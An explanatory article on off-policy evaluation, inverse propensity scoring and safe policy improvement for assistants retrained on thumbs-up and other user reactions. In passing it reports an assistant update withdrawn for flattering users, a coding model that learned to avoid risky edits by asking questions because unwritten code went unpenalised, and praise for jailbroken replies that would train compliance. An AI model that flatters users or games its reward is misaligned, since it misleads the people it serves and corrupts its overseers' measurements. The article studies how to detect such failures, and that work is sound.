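# Safe policy improvement and off-policy evaluation for assistants that learn from logged user feedback

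## What a log of user reactions can and cannot show

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new version of a decision-making system would perform, using records of how an older version behaved. Safe policy improvement means changing such a system only in ways that, with high probability, do not make it perform worse. Much of the early work concerned online advertising and news recommendation. Companies that retrain AI assistants on user reactions, such as thumbs-up, hearts, clicks, accepted edits, and complaints, now face the same problems.

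Companies commonly retrain assistants on logged user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive generations of a chat model that Meta refined with data from internal testers and from users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The training signals Meta tried include hearts, thumbs up or down, written comments, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. At the phone maker OPPO, whose assistant has over 150 million monthly users, a model suggests opening queries, and the developers periodically update it on recent clicks (*InitGen*, 2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor, can ship a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Errors in these loops reach the public quickly. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and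 began to withdraw it after three days because it flattered users, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

All these records show only how users reacted to the old version's replies. The next version will reply differently, and no user has yet reacted to those replies.

### Situations, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model this setting as a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, whose player learns about a lever only by pulling it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes one round. The system first observes a situation, such as a user's request and what it has stored about that user. It then takes an action, such as showing an advertisement or giving a reply, and receives a number for that action only.

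A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The logging policy is the deployed policy that produced the log, and a candidate policy is one the company is considering deploying in its place.

An action can be a type of reply rather than its exact text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) describes each reply of a health-coaching assistant by two choices: which tool to use (none, web search, code or email) and whether to be concise or detailed. The log held 280 star ratings from seven students, too few for firm conclusions about coaching, but the study shows that one can describe a real assistant by a handful of reply types.

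The recorded reward is a number that the company computes from the user's reaction, using a formula that somebody has to choose. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, gave a click 1 and no click 0. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did the same with heart reactions to Meta's chatbot, so a user who disliked the reply and a user who never gives hearts both count as 0.

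In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain choose rewards so that the editor shows a code suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25%. A company less worried about interrupting programmers could choose other rewards, and a different policy would then score best on the same keystrokes.

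The value of a policy is the average recorded reward it would earn if deployed. In symbols,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]$$

where *x* is the situation, *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy *π* takes action *a* in that situation, and *q*(*x*, *a*) is the average recorded reward of that action there. The outer average runs over the situations that users bring.

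Value in this sense counts only recorded rewards, and because it is an average, it can hide losses to particular groups. Ozolcer and Bae compared four policies, and always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, that policy scored worse than never using a tool, both on satisfaction and on the objective part of the reward.

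### Why old averages do not evaluate a new policy

A log of user reactions records how a user responded to the one reply the assistant gave, but not how the same user would have responded to a different reply. This is called bandit feedback. Labelled data is more complete. If a photograph is labelled "cat", every other answer is wrong, so a developer can grade any number of new classifiers against the label. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call a log of reactions biased, because it consists mostly of the actions the old policy chose most often, and incomplete, because it lacks reactions to the alternatives.

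The plain average of the recorded rewards estimates the value of the logging policy, not the value of a candidate policy that would act differently.

Comparing the average outcome of each action can favor the worse action. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded for 273 of 350 patients (78%) and a less invasive procedure for 289 of 350 (83%). But surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had a higher overall average because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, the milder condition. Applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to all 700 patients gives about 83% for surgery and about 78% for the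 less invasive procedure.

Bottou and colleagues found the same pattern in advertising data from the search engine Bing. Users clicked the second advertisement on a page 7.5% of the time when the system predicted many clicks for the first one, and 6.2% of the time when it predicted few. When the pages were split into two groups by the prediction for the second advertisement, the relation reversed in both groups. Bottou and colleagues think this is probably because some searches come from people who want to buy something, and who click more on everything.

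Splitting the data helps only if the analyst knows what to split by. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides which treatment a patient gets, the choice is unrelated to the size of the kidney stone or anything else about the patient. For this reason, Li and colleagues tested their news recommender on logs from Yahoo's front page in which articles had been chosen at random. Analysts have a similar advantage when an assistant draws its replies at random and stores the probabilities, but they lose it when users make the choice themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) examines the case in which people pick their own language model, so the same traits can influence both which model they use and how they judge its output.

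Even in a randomised log, the average reaction to each action is enough to evaluate only those candidate policies whose actions don't depend on the situation. Suppose a candidate asks a clarifying question only when a request is ambiguous. The average reaction to clarifying questions across all requests, most of them clear, is a poor guide to how well that candidate would do.

### Evaluation, learning and safe improvement

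Off-policy evaluation uses the log to estimate the value of one given candidate policy. Off-policy learning, in the definition *CAB* (2018) uses, searches a set of policies with the same log for the one with the highest value. Searching makes estimation errors more dangerous. The estimate for a single candidate is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the candidate with the highest estimate among a thousand has quite likely been overestimated.

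Safe policy improvement adds a condition. The company names a baseline, usually the logging policy, and accepts a new policy only if

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ V(\pi_{\text{baseline}})-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here ζ is a tolerated loss and δ a tolerated risk of exceeding it. For example, if the baseline earns five thumbs-up per hundred replies, with ζ = 0.002 and δ = 0.05, the new policy may have at most a one-in-twenty chance of earning fewer than 4.8 per hundred. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses both quantities. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user sets the minimum performance directly, and the algorithm may return no new policy.

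Laroche and colleagues note that "safety" has several meanings in this literature. Some researchers use it for the ability to interrupt a system, others for exploring a hazardous environment without damage. In safe policy improvement, it refers to uncertainty about a policy's value, which is defined by recorded reward. An update that gets more thumbs-up by flattering people can therefore meet the safety condition.

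All three tasks use old data, whereas a live A/B test collects new data. The company randomly assigns users to the old policy or the candidate and compares the averages. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such tests for GitHub's coding assistant. The developers select a small random fraction of eligible users and split them equally among the versions, in most cases for at least seven days. They track the metric they hope to improve, but also how many suggestions users accept, dismiss or ignore, in case the new model improves that metric by making worse suggestions or interrupting people more.

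The live test evaluates a candidate more directly than any log can. However, Bottou and colleagues point out that it requires a complete implementation of every variant, that it typically took a couple of months in their business, and that traffic limits the number of tests. It also exposes people to the candidate before anyone knows whether it is any good. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) report in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that companies therefore tend to screen candidates on old logs and make the final decision using an A/B test.

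Konishi and colleagues also found that a live test can be worse than an offline estimate at identifying the better of two algorithms. In 10,000 simulated trials with two fairly similar algorithms, comparing the averages from an A/B test picked the worse one 27.49% of the time. A method that reweights the log of one of the two algorithms picked the worse one only 9.05% of the time, even though its estimate for each algorithm was less precise. The A/B test did worse because it scored the algorithms on different users, so one could get more generous users by chance. The offline method scored both on the same records, so a run of generous users raised both scores and largely canceled out of the difference. That advantage should shrink for a candidate whose actions rarely occur in the log.

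### A log with three styles of reply

Suppose an assistant answers every request in one of three styles: a direct reply (A), a clarifying question (B) or a flattering reply (C). The logging policy picks the style at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. The recorded reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else, including no reaction. After 10,000 replies, the log contains the following.

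| Style | Probability | Times shown | Thumbs-up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct reply | 0.90 | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| B, clarifying question | 0.09 | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| C, flattering reply | 0.01 | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The logging policy's value is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0512, or 512 thumbs-up in 10,000 replies. (Strictly speaking this is the log's estimate of the value, though with so many replies a fairly close one.)

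At face value, the log favors switching to C, because a policy that always flatters would earn 0.08, over 50% more than the present one. The kidney-stone problem doesn't arise here, since the assistant chose the styles at random. But the 8% rests on only eight people, and if three of them had not clicked, C would have done no better than A. We can calculate how uncertain an estimate based on eight thumbs-up is, but the log can't show whether the flattery did those eight people any good.

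### Four ways an update can go wrong

If the company does switch to C, four different things may spoil the result.

- Chance error: the hundred users who happened to receive a flattering reply may have been unusually generous, in which case C's true rate is below 8%.
- Poor coverage: those hundred replies may include none to a user who describes chest pain, so the log holds no reaction to what the candidate would tell such a user.
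- A reward that measures the wrong thing: people may enjoy flattery, click the thumb and be worse off for the advice that came with it.
- Drift over repeated updates: the next log will consist of reactions to flattery, and a series of further updates, each of them small, can carry the assistant far from anything in the original log.

More data of the same kind reduces chance error, and it also fixes poor coverage wherever the logging policy has some chance of taking the missing action. A log a hundred times as long would contain about 10,000 flattering replies and cut the typical chance error in C's rate to a tenth. Since this assistant chooses its style with the same probabilities in every situation, some of those replies would very probably go to users who describe chest pain. If the assistant had a rule against flattery in medical conversations, even a much longer log would contain no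 flattering replies to these users. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when the logging policy never tries some actions, one can construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows.

A larger log does not correct a faulty reward either. Jackson, Trapani and their co-authors report that Cursor's coding model learned at one point to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply, and scoring more records with the same formula would still have favoured the questions. The developers noticed the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward. An A/B test judged by the original reward alone would also have failed to reveal the problem.

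Drift is change over time. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees assume the future resembles the past, and an update can itself undermine that assumption. Bottou and colleagues describe how this happens in advertising, where ad placement affects how satisfied users are and whether they return, and also changes the data the company will use to train its later models.

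## What a reaction measures: noise, silence and bias

In the log with three styles of reply, 8% of flattering replies and 5% of direct ones got a thumbs-up. These rates rank the styles by quality only if a reaction, and the absence of one, mean the same thing for each style. That condition can fail for four reasons.

Random noise is error that affects every reply at the same rate, for example when users hit the wrong button. Reply-dependent noise affects some kinds of reply more than others. For example, users may politely give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer that didn't help them. Reactions are missing when users have an opinion but don't record it, so the company must either store a 0 or leave the reply out. Systematic bias arises when reactions record users' opinions correctly, but those opinions differ in a consistent direction from what the company wants to know, for example when users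 give a thumbs-up to bad advice because they are delighted with it.

### Random flips

Suppose a reply satisfies a share *p* of users, and each yes-or-no reaction flips with probability *e*. Positive reactions then come from satisfied users who report correctly and from dissatisfied users who report wrongly:

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e \;=\; e+(1-2e)\,p$$

As long as *e* is below one half, the observed rate rises with *p*, so the better reply still has the higher rate. But the gap between two replies shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. At *e* = 0.2, satisfaction rates of 55% and 45% appear in the log as 53% and 47%, so 60% of the gap remains. The number of records needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the company needs about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as much data.

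That figure holds for rates near the middle of the scale, but flips increase the amount of data needed even more when positive reactions are rare. If the true rates are 5% and 6%, as for direct replies and clarifying questions in the example log, flips at *e* = 0.2 turn them into observed rates of 23% and 23.6%. False positives then greatly outnumber true ones, and detecting the difference takes more than nine times as much data as it would without flips.

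Flips can also make the worse of two policies look better if they are more common in some situations than in others. Suppose half of all requests concern code, where reactions are accurate, and half concern health, where 40% of reactions flip. A candidate policy's satisfaction rate is 4 percentage points higher on code and 10 points lower on health, a true loss of 3 points on average. The flips shrink the measured health loss to 2 points, so the candidate appears to gain 1 point on average.

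Rewards with more than two values are less robust still. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) describes random perturbations that change which policy is best. With star ratings, for example, one reply might always deserve four stars, while another deserves five half the time and two the other half, an average of 3.5. If users politely give four stars when they think the reply deserves two, the second reply averages 4.5 and ranks above the first.

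### Silence

Suppose now that style A satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of those give a thumbs-up. Style C satisfies 60%, and 3% of those give a thumbs-up. Nobody clicks by mistake. If silence is stored as 0, the log shows 0.8% for A and 1.8% for C, so the worse style appears more than twice as good.

The recorded rate is the share of users who are satisfied multiplied by the share of satisfied users who react. A satisfies 80% of users and C satisfies 60%, so C's recorded rate is higher than A's if its satisfied users are more than a third likelier to click (0.8/0.6 = 1.33). In the three-style log, flattery's lead of 8% to 5% would reflect no difference in satisfaction if satisfied users were 1.6 times as likely to click when flattered.

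Leaving out silent users doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 10% of users disappointed by A give a thumbs-down, but only 1% of those disappointed by C do, perhaps because it feels rude to mark down a compliment. Per hundred replies, A then gets 0.8 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, while C gets 1.8 thumbs-up and 0.4 thumbs-down. Among users who react, 29% approve of A and 82% approve of C.

Most reactions are missing from real logs. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers used a coding assistant for nine weeks and rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, together over 200 for every dislike. Unhappy users may also leave. In a sample of 2,000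 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant responded badly to the complaint.

When users leave no explicit feedback, companies can look at other behaviour, but it is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues note that someone who shares a reply may be pleased with it or want to complain about it. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up message. They obtained a signal for about 8% of turns, with roughly seven negative messages for every positive one, and the model's label matched a human label in 75% of a sample. At first the model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step that separates the developer's own words from the pasted text.

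A language model could also guess how silent users felt. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on an equal mix of well-received and badly received replies. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the well-received replies but only 62% of the badly received ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised only 12% of the badly received ones. The researchers suspect that the models notice factual errors more easily than long-windedness or a lack of tact. If so, replacing missing reactions with the models' guesses would introduce reply-dependent noise, because the guesses would favour long-winded and tactless replies.

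### Star ratings at eBay

An early attempt to train on real reactions ran into several of these problems at once. On eBay's Spanish site, software translated product titles from English. Shoppers who hovered over a title saw the original and were asked to rate the translation out of five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

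Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the translations that shoppers had rated. The experts barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. The researchers could not tell whether shoppers were rating the translation, the picture, the product or the purchase as a whole.

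They then trained a translation model on the stars and measured its quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The model started at 28.38 and scored 28.19 after training, whether or not the stars had first been shuffled among the translations. A second method added a model that predicts the rating a translation would receive. Predicted reward rose by 1.49 from 53.93, but BLEU stayed level at 28.41 and a measure of how much editing a translation needs got worse. The prediction model had greatly overrated translations with major faults, so a company that judged the update by predicted stars would have approved it.

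The model had never seen product titles before, and training on them improved it whatever their ratings. Training only on five-star translations raised BLEU to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size reached 34.16, and all the logged translations together reached 34.47.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with feedback that shoppers gave unintentionally. The site translated a shopper's Spanish query into English, searched for products and showed their titles in Spanish. When the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers scored its translation by how many of the query's words it contained. Training on about 160,000 such records gave the best BLEU score, 34.52, though training on the translations alone had already reached 34.39. The feedback more clearly raised the share of query words that appeared in the titles, from 63% to 68%. Because the training rewarded this overlap, the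 increase shows that the signal was learnable but is weaker evidence that the translations were better in other ways. Still, unlike a star rating, a query describes what the shopper was looking for in the shopper's own words.

### Feedback inside chats

Chat users also put their reactions into words. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The classifier labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) annotated 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues also count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback.

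Using a model to read these messages adds more noise. With the best instructions Liu and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Reducing a comment to one number also loses information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both be scored 0.8.

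In conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Users praised the replies that complied, to get more like them. Training on this praise, though it is sincere, would teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues measured how much damage a few misleading reactions of this kind can do. They trained a reward model, which predicts how well users will receive a reply, on about 186,000 reactions from WildChat. In 572 cases, users had complained about a justified refusal, and the researchers corrected those labels. With the corrections, a small version of the model scored the refusal higher in 90% of test cases where refusing was right. Without them, it did so in only 28.5%. The model trained without corrections was better at recognising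 harmless requests (97%, compared with 72%), but only because it scored refusals lower in general.

The corrected labels were 0.3% of the data. Random flips at that rate would shrink every gap by 0.6%, too little to notice. The complaints accurately recorded the user's mood and were wrong only as a measure of quality, but these errors mattered because they all concerned one kind of reply. An average over the whole log can hide such a problem. Liu and colleagues found refusals in under 1% of WildChat replies, with no meaningful difference in frequency between replies that drew complaints and replies in general.

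Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining feedback is. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. They then trained two small models on the rewrites. Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but hurt in all four on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex.

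*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the fault lies in the grading, which both benchmarks leave to a language model. On 1,000 complaints from real chats, a strong model resolved the issue in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% with it. A smaller model went from 26% to 53%. A language model then compared the two replies in the cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the reply that had fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the strong model and 54% for the smaller one.

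The figures from real chats somewhat overstate how much feedback helps. A reply counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint, and human judgments agreed with this measure only weakly (a kappa of 0.24). A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers planted errors in good replies and so knew what needed fixing. Simulated feedback raised the strong model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%. But the researchers did not train any model on the feedback, so they have not shown that better grading would reverse Liu and colleagues' training results.

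They also found that only 48% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest expressed personal wishes, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe. These complaints are accurate for the users who made them, but training on them for all users adds noise.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of filtering by a language model, which it calls the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". A user's correction that is far from the model's predictions may be nonsense or something the model has yet to learn, and the model cannot distinguish the two. The paper's system trains directly on groups of feedback close to the model's predictions. For the other groups, it trains a separate critic that suggests revisions, which lowers the risk of learning nonsense. The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a stricter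 filter would lose feedback on problems that a model could not fix without help, since their judge was weakest on those problems.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a company knows how often reactions flip, it can undo the effect on the average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the recorded reward *r̃*, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^{+}}{1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}}$$

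where ρ⁺ is the probability that a bad reply receives a 1 and ρ⁻ the probability that a good reply receives a 0. With both at 0.2, a thumbs-up counts as 1.33 and its absence as −0.33. A good reply then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) had already used such a "surrogate reward", and both works take the idea from research on mislabelled training data.

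The correction restores the gaps between replies to full size, but it enlarges the chance error by the same factor, so the company still needs 2.8 times as much data. It also leaves every ranking unchanged if the flip rates are the same everywhere. It can still help training, however. El Mansouri and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems, using an automatic grader that rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, and it raised a small model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. Their training method weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the noise had weakened the reward relative to the penalty.

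The method assumes that every reply is either right or wrong, that reactions are correct more often than chance, and that all replies of the same quality face the same flip rates. If flattery draws more false thumbs-up than plain answers, the company needs separate rates for flattery. It must also estimate the rates from cases where it knows the truth, and El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 problems with known answers for this. Chat questions seldom come with known answers, and the experts at eBay agreed too little to provide them.

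### Correcting for silence

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used a simulation to test corrections for missing reactions. They took a public set of chatbot replies scored by GPT-4, counted 62% of the replies as good, and sorted them by topic. They then simulated users who reacted more often on some topics than others, and up to ten times as often when dissatisfied. A plain average of these reactions put the share of good replies at 26%.

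A standard remedy is to give more weight to reactions from topics where few users react. This assumes that within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to react. When this held in the simulation, the weighted estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. When dissatisfied users were more likely to react, the estimate was 38%.

The log alone cannot determine what share of users are satisfied. For each topic, the company has two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, how often they react, and how often dissatisfied users react. In the earlier example, C's 1.8% could mean that 60% of users are satisfied and 3% of those click, but it also fits 90% satisfied with 2% clicking, or 18% satisfied with 10% clicking.

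Morandi and Viswanathan therefore used rough outside figures for the reaction rates, about 7% for satisfied users and 2.5 times that for dissatisfied ones. Their estimate rose to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. The assumed rates were close to those they had built into the simulation, where satisfied users reacted 2% to 12% of the time. In a run where satisfaction did not affect who reacted, the same assumptions produced an error of 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for the plain average.

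A feedback dashboard shows thumbs-up per reply, which is the reaction rate multiplied by the unknown share of satisfied users. Operators therefore can't read the reaction rate directly off a dashboard, as the paper claims they can. To separate the two, a company could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and get nearly all of them to answer. To compare styles A and C, it would have to do this for each style.

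### What more data cures

As a log grows, chance error shrinks and each estimate approaches the expected value of the recorded feedback. If reactions are flipped at random at a constant rate below one half, these expected values still rank the replies correctly, so enough data will recover the right order. The amount of data needed grows as the flip rate approaches one half. At one half, every reply has an observed rate of 50%, and no amount of data can recover the order. The eBay stars were probably near that point, since the model learned no more from them than from shuffled stars.

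Because of silence, collecting more data can make a company more certain of a wrong ranking. In the example with recorded rates of 0.8% and 1.8%, style C is worse but leads by about 1 percentage point. After 1,000 replies in each style, the standard error of that lead is 0.5 points, and a cautious analyst might still hesitate. After 100,000 replies in each style, it is 0.05 points, and the company is practically certain that the worse style is better. More data has the same effect when reply-dependent noise is strong enough to reverse a ranking, and when there is systematic bias. Correcting for silence or reply-dependent noise requires outside knowledge of how often each kind of reply draws a reaction or a false one. Systematic bias requires a different measurement, such as whether the advice worked.

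The number of users behind the data also matters. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the set with more users consistently produced the better reward model. A harsh or careless user skews all of their own feedback in the same way, and including more users dilutes that effect. It does not remove habits that most users share, such as a readiness to reward flattery.

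## Inverse propensity scoring: reweighting the log

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses the old policy's log to estimate the recorded reward a candidate policy would earn. It counts some records more heavily than others. If the candidate would take an action ten times as often as the old policy did, each record of that action counts ten times.

### Derivation

The value of a candidate π is an average over the actions that π would choose, but the log contains actions that the logging policy, written π₀, chose. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(*a* | *x*) bridges the gap:

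$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,w(x,a)\,q(x,a)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's own actions, so the log can estimate it. The factor *w*(*x*, *a*) is the importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of taking the action divided by the logging policy's. For *n* records, each with a situation *xᵢ*, an action *aᵢ*, a reward *rᵢ* and a propensity *pᵢ* (the probability with which the logging policy chose *aᵢ*), the estimator is

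$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs the logging policy could have produced equals V(π). In a given situation *x*, the logging policy takes action *a* with probability π₀(*a* | *x*), and the reward then averages *q*(*x*, *a*). The expected value of *wᵢrᵢ* in that situation is therefore the sum of π₀ × (π/π₀) × *q* over all actions, which is the sum of π × *q*. Averaging over situations gives V(π). Since *wᵢrᵢ* has this expected value for every record, the mean over records has it too.

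Because the weight depends on the situation, IPS can evaluate policies that choose a style based on the request, which the average reaction to each style cannot do. For example, one candidate asks a clarifying question (B) when a request is ambiguous and otherwise replies directly (A). Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests in the three-style log were ambiguous. Of these, 90 received clarifying questions, which got 18 thumbs-up. Of the clear requests, 8,100 received direct replies, which got 414. The records in these two groups have weights of 1/0.09 and 1/0.90, respectively, and all others have weight 0. The estimated thumbs-up rate is (18/0.09 + 414/0.90)/10,000 = 0.066, which is higher than for always asking (0.060) or never asking (0.050).

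### What the proof assumes

The weights require the propensities that the logging policy actually used, so the system should store them at the moment it replies.

Dividing by π₀ requires coverage, meaning that the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take and that could earn a reward. A policy that always gives the same reply to the same request fails this condition, as does one with a rule against flattery in medical conversations. In those conversations, IPS would in effect estimate the reward of a candidate that flatters everyone as zero.

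The proof also assumes that the average reward logged for an action in situation *x* equals the average reward the action would earn if a new policy chose it there. This assumption fails if something missing from the log influenced both the action and the reward, as stone size would have done in the kidney-stone comparison if nobody had recorded it.

Even when all three assumptions hold, IPS is unbiased only for the recorded reward, and any bias in users' reactions carries over into the estimate.

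### Why small propensities make the estimate noisy

The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}\big)=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w^2r^2\big]-V(\pi)^2\Big)$$

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an identity that makes this easier to interpret: the average of *w*²*r*² over the logging policy's actions equals the average of *wr*² over the candidate's actions. The variance is therefore large when the candidate often takes actions that the logging policy rarely took. If the candidate always takes one action, with propensity *p* and thumbs-up rate *q*, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

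$$\sqrt{\frac{q/p-q^2}{n}}$$

As *p* approaches zero, this grows without limit. Suppose the assistant had flattered only one user in 10,000, and 8% of flattered users click thumbs-up. In a log of 10,000 replies, each thumbs-up for flattery would have a weight of 10,000 and add 100 percentage points to the estimate. About 92% of such logs would contain no thumbs-up for flattery and give an estimate of 0%, while the other 8% would give 100% or more. The average over all these logs is still 8%, consistent with the proof.

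Spreading the old policy's choices evenly doesn't always improve the estimates. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example where the candidate policy chooses evenly among the ten best actions. With a small log from a policy that chose uniformly among all actions, many estimates were close to zero or one. Uniform logging uses up records on actions the candidate would never take.

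### The three-style log

For the policy "always C", every flattering reply has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and every other record has a weight of 0. The estimate is 8 × 100/10,000 = 0.080, with a standard error of 0.028. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.025 to 0.135. This includes the current policy's value of 0.0512, so we cannot conclude from the log that flattery would earn more thumbs-up.

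Each of the eight thumbs-up adds 0.01 to the estimate. With seven, the estimate would be 0.07, and with nine, 0.09. The 9,900 replies in other styles have no effect on it.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of information as a number of records. Owen gives the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. It equals *n* when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single record has nearly all the weight.

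| Candidate | Largest weight | Estimated value | Standard error | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 9,000 |
| Always B | 11.1 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 900 |
| Always C | 100 | 0.080 | 0.028 | 100 |
| 81% A, 9% B, 10% C | 10 | 0.054 | 0.003 | about 5,500 |

The candidate in the last row flatters ten times as often as the present policy but still gives mostly direct replies. Although its effective sample size looks adequate, its estimated gain over the present policy is only 0.0027, with a standard error of 0.0026. The log contains enough direct replies to estimate this candidate's value fairly precisely, but the case for the change still depends on the same eight thumbs-up.

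The gain has a smaller standard error than the value because both policies are scored on the same records:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1-\hat V_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat V_1,\hat V_2)$$

With two separate logs of this size, the covariance would be zero and the standard error of the gain would be 0.0041. Konishi and colleagues benefited from this covariance in offline comparisons and also used it in live testing. Their method compares each tested algorithm with a hypothetical one between the two, reweighting shared records in each comparison. In experiments with logs from a video recommender, it matched the error rate of existing methods with half as much test data.

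### Clipping

The simplest way to limit the variance is to cap the weights at some number *M*:

$$\hat V^{M}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{M,w_i\}\,r_i$$

With *M* = 20, the estimate for "always C" falls from 0.080 to 0.016 and its standard error from 0.028 to 0.006. The clipped estimate is stable, but on average it equals only a fifth of C's true rate. The weights for A and B are below the cap, so their estimates don't change, and C drops from first place to last. Anyone who saw only the clipped estimate and its small standard error would be fairly confident that users dislike flattery.

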